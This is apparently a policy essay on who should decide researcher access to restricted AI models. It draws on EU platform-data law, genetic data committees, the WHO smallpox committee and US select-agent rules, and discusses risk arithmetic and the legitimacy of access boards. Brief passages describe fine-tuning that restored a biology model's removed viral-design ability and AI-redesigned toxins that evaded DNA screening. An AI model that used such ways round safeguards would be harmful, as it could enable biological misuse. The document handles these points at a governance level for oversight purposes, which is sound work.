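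Regulators and courts can now act against a company that refuses researchers too often. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data before Hungary's elections. The court also confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country. In July X promised to make access free, speed up its decisions and let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts the promises will last, partly because the Commission disclosed few details of them.

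These cases suggest that a right to access needs a court or regulator that can enforce it, but they don't show that regulators choose researchers better than companies do. The regulators had let in nobody, while TikTok had let in many people, though the data it shared was much less sensitive.

### What about ChatGPT?

Article 40 will soon cover an AI company for the first time. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, because it can search the web and has enough users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules.

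Vermeulen, who also co-wrote the 2024 report calling for a similar law on AI, thinks researchers could use Article 40 to study how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. He and Lemoine are less sure about the rest of the service. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, but much of what people do with it doesn't involve searching. It's unclear whether regulators will treat ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include when it assesses risks.

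The virologist could perhaps ask for records of how often ChatGPT's safeguards blocked questions about growing viruses. She would have to argue that this was a systemic risk to public health or security and explain how she would protect users' conversations. She couldn't count on getting a version without those safeguards, because the law gives researchers data that a company has, and nobody has yet persuaded a regulator that this includes a different version of the product. Her vaccine project wouldn't qualify, because it isn't about ChatGPT's risks.

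### Committees that also hold the data

Genetic research has a longer record of outsiders deciding who gets data. Since 2007, NIH-funded scientists have deposited genetic data from their studies in a shared database called dbGaP. Other researchers apply to a data access committee of NIH staff. The committee mainly checks whether the proposed research fits what the people in the study agreed to. Someone who gave a blood sample only for diabetes research, for example, hasn't agreed to a study of intelligence. The applicant's university must also sign the request and take responsibility for keeping the data secure.

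The committees don't need to rank projects, because giving one researcher a copy of the data doesn't leave less for others. Dina Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014 that the NIH's committees had received roughly 17,700 requests in about six years and approved around 70 per cent of them.

Access is more uneven when each hospital or research consortium runs its own committee. Katrina Learned and colleagues, who collect data on childhood cancers from many sources, described in 2019 how differing forms, contracts and procedures delayed their work, sometimes for months. Mahsa Shabani and Pascal Borry interviewed committee members and other experts for a 2016 study, and heard concerns that committees could do little to monitor researchers after approval. A later international survey of committee members by Jonathan Lawson and colleagues also found that procedures varied. None of these researchers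 gave the same application to several committees, so their studies don't show how often committees would decide differently.

The NIH's committees have an advantage over Social Science One because the NIH already holds the data. Once a committee approves a request, the scientist who ran the original study can't delay the download or leave out half the participants. She could have deposited faulty data, but she wouldn't have known who would later ask for it or what they hoped to find.

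### Did it matter who chose the researchers?

Outside selection mattered less than the designers of Social Science One had hoped. Peer review probably kept Facebook from excluding its critics, and it gave researchers without contacts at the company a fair chance. But every winner got the same late and faulty dataset, so other winners would have had the same trouble. The 2020 election team was chosen less independently but learned much more, because Meta put staff and data into the work. Two projects aren't enough to prove a rule, and Meta may have cooperated more in 2020 because it had learned from the first attempt.

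The funders had little power once Facebook missed its deadline. They could withdraw only their own money, which hurt the researchers more than the company. A review board for AI would be in the same position if a developer accepted all its recommendations and then took a year to give any researcher access to the model. An outside body that chooses researchers therefore needs some control over whether and when they get access, either by holding the model itself, as the NIH holds genetic data, or by being able to fine the developer.

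It also needs a way to check what the company delivers. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies which found that the platforms' research tools leave out about half of what people see on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Researchers who relied on these tools could reach the wrong conclusion even if their methods were sound.

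With an AI model, the check could be fairly simple. If a regulator suspected that the researchers' version had a hidden extra filter, its staff could send the same secret set of prompts to that version and to the one the developer uses internally, then compare the output probabilities. These should be almost identical if the versions and settings are the same. The regulator would have to repeat the test during the study and visit the developer to make sure that it was testing the internal version.

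### Extending Article 40 to restricted models

A version of Article 40 for AI would have to cover models that few people use. The 45-million-user threshold would leave out Mythos 5.2, which developers restrict so that few people have it. That threshold makes sense for social media, whose harms grow with its audience, but a threshold for AI should depend on what a model can do. The law would also have to name the kinds of access that researchers can request, such as fine-tuning a model, examining its internals or using a version with fewer safeguards. Otherwise a developer could claim to comply by sharing only a spreadsheet of test results.

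The platform's second ground for objecting would need rewriting too. It covers threats to the company's service and secrets, but not the danger that a researcher could use what she gets to hurt other people. If the law added that danger as a third ground, the regulator would need help judging developers' claims about it. Advice from independent experts is optional under the delegated act, but it should be compulsory for versions without safeguards.

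The regulator would also need far more staff. Irish officials handle most of the applications to social media companies, and after more than ten months they had approved none, even though there were only about 50.

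## How does choosing who may handle something dangerous differ from choosing whom to fund?

A bad grant mostly wastes money, but giving the wrong person access to something dangerous can hurt people who never applied, and the damage can far exceed the project's budget. Refusing the right person can also hurt outsiders, since patients may wait longer for a vaccine, so turning everyone away isn't automatically safe.

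A simple rule covers both mistakes. Access is worth granting when the expected benefit (B) is greater than the chance of misuse (p) times the harm it would do (H):

B > p × H

Whoever decides on access should count only the extra chance of harm that access creates. If a poisoner could get the same help from a free model, refusing him access would not prevent any harm.

A grant panel estimates only a project's expected benefit, but whoever decides access to a dangerous AI model must also estimate the expected harm. Suppose a virologist's vaccine project has an expected benefit of $200,000, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone in her laboratory would misuse the model. If misuse would do $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 and she should get access. If it would do $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million and she shouldn't, although neither she nor her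 project has changed.

### Small risks add up

The university example used a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of misuse for each researcher. At that rate, an access scheme with 50 approved people has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one incident in a year. With 500 people, the chance is about 39 per cent in a year and 92 per cent over five years.

A panel that judges one proposal at a time sees a risk of 0.1 per cent each time and may approve all 500. Approving them all would be fine if each project's benefit really exceeded its expected harm, because the total benefit would then exceed the total expected harm. But benefits overlap, so the fortieth laboratory working on the same vaccine adds less than the first, while its risk is just as large. The public might also reject a 39 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident even if the benefits were greater on average. So somebody has to keep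 track of the total risk. A limit of 5 per cent a year would leave room for 51 people at 0.1 per cent each.

Better controls make room for more people. These are invented figures for 500 approved researchers:

| Terms of access | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| Full access all year, no monitoring | 39% |
| Full access, but for only three months each | 12% |
| Full access all year, with monitoring that stops four in five incidents | 10% |
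| The same monitoring, with full access for 50 people and a version a tenth as risky for the other 450 | 2% |

The last row shows why it matters to ask what each researcher needs, since most of the 500 might never notice they had the narrower version. None of these controls works once a researcher has a copy of the weights.

The sums also assume that incidents are independent. If all 500 people log in through the same faulty system, one thief could take over many accounts at once.

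### The smallpox committee

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories now officially hold the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state centre in Siberia. WHO's member states planned to destroy both stocks in 1999, but postponed this so that scientists could develop better tests, drugs and vaccines. They created the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, named after the smallpox virus, to oversee the work.

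*Global Governance of "Contentious" Science* (Tucker and Okutani, 2004) is the best independent account of the committee's early years. WHO looked for the world's leading experts on poxviruses but also had to draw members from all six of its regions. It chose 16 voting members and ten advisers. WHO's current list has 17 people from 12 countries, plus one representative from each of the two laboratories. The committee has no seats for the public, and its chair works for Britain's defence laboratory. Members serve as individual experts, but in 2021 five declared that they worked for government agencies (WHO, 2022).

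The two laboratories submit the proposals. According to *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021), the whole committee or a smaller group of experts discusses each one, then refuses permission or grants it for a defined purpose and period. Scientists who haven't finished when the period ends have to ask for an extension. In a CDC presentation, *Report on work with live variola virus*, Hutson adds that the committee votes every year on all work with the live virus. The CDC has to show promising results from related viruses and explain why those viruses aren't enough. In late 2023, the CDC had eight approved projects: three on treatments, two on vaccines, two on diagnostic tests and one on infecting mice.

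Outside scientists work with the virus where it is kept, as teams from the US Army and Britain's defence laboratory have done at the CDC. Other laboratories could request pieces of its DNA, which can't infect anyone, but under rules from 1994 none could hold more than 20 per cent of the full sequence or pass the pieces on. This is a form of structured access, with narrower access for people who don't need the whole virus.

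#### Disputes over hybrids and genetic engineering

In 2002 the committee recommended destroying some hybrids of smallpox and animal viruses that a British scientist had made decades earlier. The CDC held the hybrids, and the US government refused to destroy them because officials feared this would lead to yearly demands to destroy more of the collection. The committee repeated its recommendation in 2003, with one member dissenting (WHO, 2004). But a WHO official told Tucker and Okutani that the organisation had no way to enforce it.

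Genetic engineering caused a longer argument. A US Army researcher wanted to add a gene that makes infected cells glow green, so scientists could test drugs much faster. The committee approved this in 2004 with many conditions. Walgate, in *Gene manipulation for variola?*, reported that neither the chair nor WHO would say who had proposed it, although Tucker and Okutani had named him.

WHO's director-general then rejected another of the committee's recommendations, which would have let scientists put smallpox genes into related viruses. He sent four others to the member states, including the one on genetic modification. In 2007 the member states resolved that researchers shouldn't genetically engineer the virus at all, according to Third World Network's *No compelling public health reason to retain smallpox virus stocks* (2011). The experts had judged each experiment by its own risks and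 benefits, while governments worried about what approving one would lead to.

#### Can poxvirus experts judge poxvirus research?

Third World Network, which campaigns for the destruction of the virus, also objected to who was making the decisions. According to an article it carried, nearly two thirds of those attending the committee's meetings in 2005 came from the United States and Europe, and another 14 per cent from Russia. The campaigners wanted WHO to stop scientists from reviewing their own proposals. They had reason to ask, because the original five reviewers included one scientist from each of the two laboratories.

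The committee does sometimes refuse. It turned down three American proposals in 2014 and 2015 without describing them in its public report. One became public only because the scientist told a film-maker about it, according to Third World Network's *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016). He had wanted to pass the virus from monkey to monkey, which could have adapted it to a new host. Smallpox could be eradicated partly because it infected only humans. A developer's security staff would probably have approved him, since he was an experienced government biodefence scientist, even though his experiment was dangerous.

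Some researchers think the committee is too strict. In *Are We There Yet?*, Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014) complained that its focus on drugs, vaccines and tests had greatly limited basic research. Damon ran the CDC's poxvirus branch at the time, and she and Damaso now sit on the committee. All three also acknowledged that most of the experts who had reviewed the programme were leaning towards ending work with the live virus. Ten years later the committee advised keeping the virus, and member states agreed. The states plan to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

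#### Rules that depend on goodwill

A committee can oversee only the smallpox virus it knows about, and Tucker and Okutani warned that it couldn't detect secret research. Russia moved its smallpox stocks from Moscow to Siberia in 1994 and told WHO only afterwards. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland.

But the arrangement has survived the United States' withdrawal from WHO, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Three months later, the CDC still let WHO's inspectors into its smallpox laboratory. WHO reported that the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with some weaker points. The inspections benefit the United States by reassuring other countries that it isn't making a weapon. An AI developer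 might accept outside inspectors for a similar reason, but it would gain less if its rivals accepted none.

### The select agent programme

The United States regulates a much longer list of about 60 dangerous germs and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress tightened the rules after anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001. Any laboratory that keeps a listed germ must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, write a security plan, keep an inventory and allow inspections. About 230 organisations were registered in the early 2020s, down from nearly 300 in 2015.

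The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and each person either passes or fails. Grounds for failing include serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and suspected links to terrorism. Nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism also fail, unless they are permanent residents of the United States. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola and anthrax, employers must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs.

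The programme doesn't judge the quality of the research. A registered laboratory can generally run any experiment it likes with its germs, except for a few kinds that need separate permission, such as making a germ resistant to drugs. The programme vets people and buildings closely but most projects hardly at all, while the smallpox committee does nearly the opposite.

In 2007 the CDC stopped all work on listed germs at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection. The university later paid a $1 million fine. The case shows that a regulator can act quickly when it controls permission, but other laboratories may also have learned that failing to report an infection is punished only if somebody finds out.

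#### What the checks did to research

In 2010, Beatriz Dias and colleagues examined published papers on anthrax and Ebola to look for effects of the rules, using a less restricted bacterium for comparison. They found more papers, more authors and more collaboration after 2002. Research didn't become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions, which critics had feared would happen. But authors left the field faster, and each million dollars of funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before.

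Both results are hard to interpret because the government was also spending much more on biodefence at the time. The extra papers may have come from the extra money. Some of the fall in efficiency may have come from building new laboratories, or from funding projects that wouldn't have won money in a tighter year. The study is good evidence that a field can grow under strict security, but it doesn't show how much the security itself hindered research.

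### Grant panels and germ control compared

| | Grant panel | Smallpox committee | Select agent programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this good research? | Does this project need the live virus? | Are this person and laboratory safe? |
| Secrecy | Keeps reviews private, publishes awards | Publishes meeting reports, sometimes without details of refused projects | Keeps laboratories' security details from the public |
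| Security checks | Few | WHO inspects both sites every two years | FBI checks on people, inspections of laboratories |
| Nationality | Depends on the funder | Members from every region, virus in two countries | Bars some nationals |
| Power to withdraw | Can stop payments | Can let permission lapse, but can't enforce it | Can suspend a person or a whole laboratory |

An AI developer or regulator would want the select agent programme's power to withdraw access and the smallpox committee's review of each experiment. Neither system has a grant panel's method for choosing between good projects, because the select agent programme has no fixed number of places and the smallpox committee gets few proposals.

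### A safety check, then a judgement of merit

These systems suggest a two-stage design. Applicants first pass or fail a safety check. If more applicants pass than there are places, reviewers then judge merit or draw lots among the good proposals.

Suppose 200 researchers ask for a model without its biology safeguards, and the limit on total risk allows 50:

1. Security staff check each applicant's identity, record and computer security, while biosecurity experts check what the experiment could produce. The standard depends on the kind of access, so it is higher for weights than for prompts.
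2. Forty fail. They get a reason where that is safe, and can apply for a narrower version.
3. Reviewers who know nothing about the security findings read the other 160 proposals and reject 60 as weak.
4. The remaining 100 enter a draw for the 50 places.
5. Access ends on a fixed date, and security staff can suspend it on the same day if they see a problem.

If there were room for all 160, the scheme could skip the second stage and admit them all.

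The virologist who wants to test whether a model can coach an amateur could pass the first stage by keeping her transcripts on the developer's machines. Nobody would have to decide whether her idea was good enough to excuse poor security.

That separation doesn't quite follow the rule at the start of this section. Under that rule, an enormous benefit could justify a larger risk, so a brilliant applicant should be able to pass with slightly worse security. But reviewers would then have to put numbers on both benefit and risk, and they are bad at ranking good proposals even when danger isn't involved. They would also be trading risk for benefit on behalf of people who have no part in the decision. A fixed pass mark rejects a few good projects, but it keeps reviewers from overlooking a weak security plan because they are excited about the science.

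Full safety checks on 200 applicants for 50 places would be expensive. Reviewers could reject the hopeless proposals first, as long as the lottery still came after the safety check.

### Tiered access to biological AI tools

Some AI models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and their makers have often published the weights. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released one called Evo 2 in February 2025. The institute had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. Later that year, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. Excluding the data therefore makes misuse harder, but doesn't prevent it once anyone can download the weights.

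In October 2025, Microsoft researchers Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. Publishing everything would have shown poisoners how to avoid the screening, so the researchers gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by danger. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and why they need it, and experts review the requests. Microsoft therefore doesn't decide who sees the sensitive material from its own research, which is rare in AI.

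In 2026 Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed tiered access to the data that these models learn from. Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need approval for the small part that could teach a model to make a virus more dangerous. This could work well for new data, because developers can't train a model on results they don't have, but it would do little about sequences already public.

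*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) suggests a more general tool, a grid that forms part of a Responsible Access Policy. Its rows are groups of users, from government institutes to the public, and its columns are kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. A company fills in each box with its evidence on whether that combination is safe, unsafe or still unclear. For a biological model, the box for academics who want to fine-tune it would probably be the hardest to fill. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests may not detect the change.

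All these tiers lose their value if the same ability is freely available elsewhere. The smallpox committee has this problem too. About 50 genetic sequences of the virus are in public databases, and Moss and Smith point out that scientists can now build poxviruses from synthetic DNA, which might make destroying the stocks pointless.

### Who fails a security check?

Security checks can shut out people who pose no danger. The select agent programme's nationality rule excludes an Iranian doctoral student for her passport alone, and the American directive of June 2026 excluded every foreigner. Small institutions may also be unable to afford the locks, staff and paperwork.

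The smallpox system partly solves this problem by letting visiting scientists use the CDC's secure laboratory instead of building their own. An AI developer could do this much more cheaply by letting researchers work remotely on its own machines. A small university would then only need to show that it could protect the login and identify the person using it. Nationality could prompt extra questions where there is a specific concern about spying, but it is a poor test for access. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters came from an American scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial.

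### Can anyone measure the risk?

The 0.1 per cent above is invented because nobody has a good figure for AI. Kembery and Reed expect modelling different malicious users to be a significant challenge. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson write in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that experts lack data on how much risk each kind of access adds, so arguments for and against access often rest on theory.

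Richard Henkel and colleagues reported in 2012 that germ laboratories in the select agent programme had sent the CDC 727 reports of possible losses or releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers caught an infection, but there were no confirmed thefts. About 10,000 people had access each year, or roughly 70,000 person-years in total. With no confirmed thefts in that time, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3 in 70,000, or 0.004 per cent per person a year. At that rate, 500 people would have about a 2 per cent chance of an incident in a year instead of 39 per cent.

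The germ figures are reassuring about vetted scientists, but they may make AI access look safer than it is. A researcher can copy a model's answer without leaving a gap in an inventory, and needs no laboratory skills to use it in a cyberattack. The figures also include only what laboratories noticed and reported.

A developer could collect better evidence by starting with a small group. Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period in a secure, closely monitored service when the evidence is unclear. If 50 researchers used the model for six months, the developer could count blocked requests, stolen passwords and broken rules. It probably wouldn't see any serious misuse, since even if each researcher posed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, only about 2 per cent of such trials would include a case. But it would learn how often its monitoring missed test violations planted by its staff, and it could use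 that rate directly to estimate p.

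## What would give anyone the right to decide?

Even if a developer could measure exactly how risky each kind of access is, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of a vaccine. That decision affects people who never agreed to it, so whoever makes it should be able to explain what gives them the right.

A legitimate decision can still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on public health ethics, gives the example of a fair trial, where people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate even if they think it is wrong. A researcher who is refused access might likewise accept a decision she disagrees with if the right body made it in the right way. However, a company could pick excellent researchers without having the right to pick them.

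*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has one. Buchanan and Keohane also think a legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow its rules, even rules they dislike. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a silly rule. Researchers haven't joined anything comparable, so an access scheme needs some other basis for expecting them to accept a refusal.

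### The argument for sharing the decision

The case for a multi-stakeholder body has three premises:

- Access to restricted models affects what people learn about them and who gains power from them.
- People outside AI research bear much of the risk.
- Developers have their own interests in who gets access.

The conclusion is that developers shouldn't make the choice alone.

Access affects knowledge most when researchers want to study the model itself, since whoever grants access can block the study. If the study can wait, this may not matter much, because the public got Fable 5 two months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos, and researchers can learn plenty from ordinary models. But a two-month delay can still do harm if hospitals already depend on a restricted model with an undiscovered flaw, or if a security firm with access wins its rivals' customers in that time.

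Outsiders bear risks, because a cyberattack on a hospital hurts patients who have never heard of Mythos, but that doesn't automatically give them a vote. People who live near a chemical plant expect the law to protect them, but they don't hire the plant's chemists. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) agrees with the philosopher Thomas Christiano that decisions can affect people across borders without giving everyone a right to global democracy. Protection and a way to complain might be enough, but someone still has to decide how much protection is enough, and outsiders have no say if developers and researchers settle that between themselves.

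Companies have sometimes acted on their interests in terrible ways. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid evidence that their products were harmful. But academics want access and publications, officials want control, and campaigners want attention, so replacing one interested party with four doesn't remove self-interest. Having four may still help, because a charity has no reason to bury a study that embarrasses a developer. It helps less where the members' interests overlap. Companies and academics both gain from more AI research, so they may too easily agree to accept a risk to everyone else.

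Owners have limited rights over dangerous property. A laboratory that keeps anthrax, for example, can't give it to anyone it likes. Such limits weaken another objection to the conclusion, which is that the developer built and paid for the model, and companies can normally choose their customers.

A harder problem is that the three premises support some limit on developers' choice, but not a mixed board in particular. A law, a regulator or a published procedure with an independent appeal could also limit the developer, so supporters of a board still have to show that it would do better than these alternatives.

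### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, divided democratic legitimacy into two kinds. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process between participation and results. That process should be effective, open, inclusive and accountable, and the people running it should listen to the groups concerned.

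An access scheme can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Project Glasswing got useful results quickly, but outsiders had no part in choosing the partners and no published way to apply. A board with seats for everyone could have the opposite problem if it took a year to answer applications. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that a good process is indispensable but can't replace participation or results. So a developer can't earn the right to choose just by publishing a good application process.

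Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without a world government above them. They argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make such a body legitimate. A dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy may have joined only because staying out would have harmed it too much. They also argue that legitimacy doesn't require global democracy, because the world lacks the shared political community and institutions to make it work.

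They propose three tests instead:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it meets, though in extreme circumstances it might be legitimate without meeting all three. The International Monetary Fund failed the last test in the 1990s, according to research they cite, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An access scheme that bent its published criteria for a developer's business partners would fail the same test.

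Buchanan and Keohane also warn that it isn't enough to ask whether an institution is accountable. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which doesn't ensure that it considers the people its decisions affect. An access board could similarly answer to the companies that fund it and ignore everyone else. To prevent this, outsiders need enough information to challenge the board's goals and the choice of whom it answers to, as well as its individual decisions.

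### Four conditions for fair rationing

In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a more practical test while writing about health insurers, which limit the treatments they pay for. A for-profit insurer resembles an AI developer more closely than the World Bank does.

Dupras, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, explain how health services have since used the test to decide which treatments to cover and how to share out organs for transplant. It has four conditions:

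1. Anyone can find out what the decision-maker decided and why.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it.
4. Somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other conditions.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes fair-minded people as those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. By that standard, the people deciding on access could turn a researcher down because they have only 50 places, but not because her last paper embarrassed them.

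| | Company choice | US trusted-partner list | Advisory board | Accredited institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Partly: Anthropic publishes requirements but doesn't promise to explain refusals | No: criteria and most names are secret | Mostly: the public learns when a developer overrules the board, though perhaps not why | Possible, if the accreditor requires universities to publish them |
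| Relevant reasons | Mostly, but vague terms leave room for commercial motives | Unknown, though the June ban relied on nationality | Yes for the board's advice, uncertain for the developer's final decision | Mostly, but a university may favour its own professors |
| Appeal | Weak: applicants can reapply | None that a court must hear under the order | Discussion before the decision, but no promised appeal after it | Possible, if the accreditor hears appeals |
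| Enforcement | None from outside | None that the public can see | Bad publicity | The accreditor can remove a university but can't make a developer supply a model |

None of the four meets every condition. Requiring reasons probably matters more than it sounds. Dupras and colleagues had earlier looked at 58 published genetic studies and found that 45 left out data from minority groups, 31 of them without any justification from the researchers.

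Critics of the test say that people can disagree about what counts as relevant. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting priorities in healthcare, reviews these objections and adds that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. If an AI developer, for example, refuses a university access because a rival could copy the model through the university's account, the developer would call that security, but the university might call it protecting profits. The four conditions don't settle who is right, but they would at least force the developer to state its reason where others could dispute it.

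### How well have multi-stakeholder bodies worked?

Companies and campaigners have run multi-stakeholder bodies since the 1990s, mostly to deal with problems such as forced labour and deforestation. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 of them, including Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, had spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people and reading the bodies' rules.

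It concluded that these initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to protect people from abuse by companies. Some of the details are directly relevant to an access board:

- Almost all had seats for companies and civil society, but only 13 per cent had seats for the people most affected, such as farm workers. None gave those people a majority.
- Most required no unannounced inspections.
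- Of the 18 that could discipline their members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled.
- Almost a third had no complaints procedure. Of the 27 that did, seven published the outcomes of particular complaints.

A seat also didn't guarantee influence. Campaign groups had less money and technical help than the companies, and they needed a majority or a consensus to change anything. Companies that opposed a reform could drag out the process until the campaigners ran short of time and money.

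Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run four of these initiatives, defended them in *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He wrote that the founders meant to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, not to replace them. He also admitted serious flaws, such as having no trade unions on the board of a body that deals with workers' rights.

ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report* objected that the report could have done more to distinguish between initiatives. ISEAL, whose members run sustainability standards, pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of the effects of such standards. It said the evidence showed that standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and protect tree cover, but agreed that standards alone can't safeguard human rights.

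Both defenders have a stake in these bodies. MSI Integrity's figures are also limited, because they mostly describe how the initiatives were designed and don't compare similar industries with and without an initiative. The report is therefore good evidence that affected people rarely had a seat or an effective complaints procedure, but weaker evidence that the initiatives achieved little.

Outsiders could check an access board's 600 decisions about researchers more easily than conditions on thousands of farms. But the board would share the initiatives' main weakness. MSI Integrity found that they could do good while companies were committed to change, but little once that goodwill ran out. It wanted governments to treat the existence of such an initiative as a sign that they needed to pass a law.

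### Who picks the members?

Liang and colleagues wanted a board that developers neither dominated nor avoided, but that goal doesn't determine who should appoint the members. Developers would be tempted to appoint friends, and ministers to appoint supporters. If members chose their own successors, they might pick only people like themselves. Each group could elect its own representatives, but "civil society" has no clear boundary, and a think tank that depends on donations from AI companies could claim one of its seats.

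One way to spread the power is to let several organisations that don't need access, such as patients' groups and national science academies, nominate qualified people for fixed terms on the board. A lottery would then choose among the nominees. Somebody would still have to choose the nominating organisations, but a legislature could do that once, in public, without knowing which applicants the board would later judge.

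The voting rule matters as much as the seats. Suppose a board has 12 members, with four each from developers, research institutions and civil society:

| Votes needed to approve a researcher | Votes needed to block | Allies the four developers need to block |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | None |

A demanding voting rule makes refusal the default, which suits a request for a model without its biology safeguards much better than it suits a critic's study of the developer. For studies that have already passed a security check, the board could instead grant access unless seven members voted against it.

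### Experts who want access themselves

The people who understand restricted models best usually want to use them. A board member who is waiting for access has a reason to support permissive rules, while one who already has it may gain from keeping competitors out. The smallpox committee had this problem when its reviewers included scientists from the two laboratories that held the virus.

Bloomfield describes American science funding as a republic in which the "public" consists of elite scientists. These scientists have technical expertise and other scientists' trust, but he says the system is vulnerable to capture, meaning it can end up serving the people it oversees. That risk matters more when mistakes can hurt people outside science.

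The Swedish fellowship study showed that it isn't enough to make members leave the room when their friends' applications are discussed. A stronger rule would make voting members give up privileged access during their term and for a year afterwards, much as Social Science One's commissioners gave up publishing research from Facebook's data. Few young scientists could accept falling that far behind, so the board would have to rely on retired researchers, people from neighbouring fields and its own technical staff. Active researchers could still advise the board without voting.

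### Company money

A board needs money for staff, and the researchers it approves need computing power. A board that had to ask a developer for its budget every year would face the same pressure to be friendly as examiners whom the developer pays.

A compulsory levy would largely solve this for the reviewing itself, which is cheap. If 1,800 reviews cost $300 each, the bill is $540,000 a year. A levy of 0.01 per cent on the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion would raise $1 million. The law would set the rate, so the developer couldn't reduce it after an unwelcome decision.

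Computing costs much more, and only the developer can supply its own model. The board would need a minimum standard of service as well as its own income, because a developer may deliver late, as Facebook did with its data.

### Countries without a seat

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to Project Glasswing because of the American directive of June 2026. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some of the roughly 200 participants kept access to the older Mythos Preview and that outsiders did not know the exact criteria. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and Dragos, both American companies, were among those that kept access.

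National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known time the United States had used export controls on a particular advanced AI model. The directive affected Europeans who couldn't vote for the government that issued it. Buchanan and Keohane describe this as a general weakness of democracies, which answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners' interests.

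Giving other countries seats would help most with general rules, such as how much risk to accept, because a misused model can do damage anywhere. The smallpox committee draws members from every region, and the Green Climate Fund divides its seats equally between developed and developing countries. But a member from Kenya couldn't overrule an American export ban, and one member can hardly represent all of Africa.

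Individual researchers might benefit more from equal treatment than from having someone from their own country on the board. A scientist in Nairobi needs the right to apply under the same criteria as one in Boston and, if she is rejected, to be told why and to appeal.

Some governments would rather not depend on anyone else's board. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that the EU would see the June shutdown as proof that Europe needs its own supply of important AI. A strong European model would give the EU something to bargain with, but most countries can't afford to build one.

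### Secret reasons

Publishing the reasons for an access decision can be dangerous. If a board told a rejected applicant exactly which step in her plan would make a virus spread faster, it would teach her how to do it. Governments may also need to withhold reasons that would expose a spy or an unpatched security flaw.

But when the case for a decision is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is strong or weak. The June directive did not specify what Anthropic was supposed to fix. Buchanan and Keohane think people should presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it.

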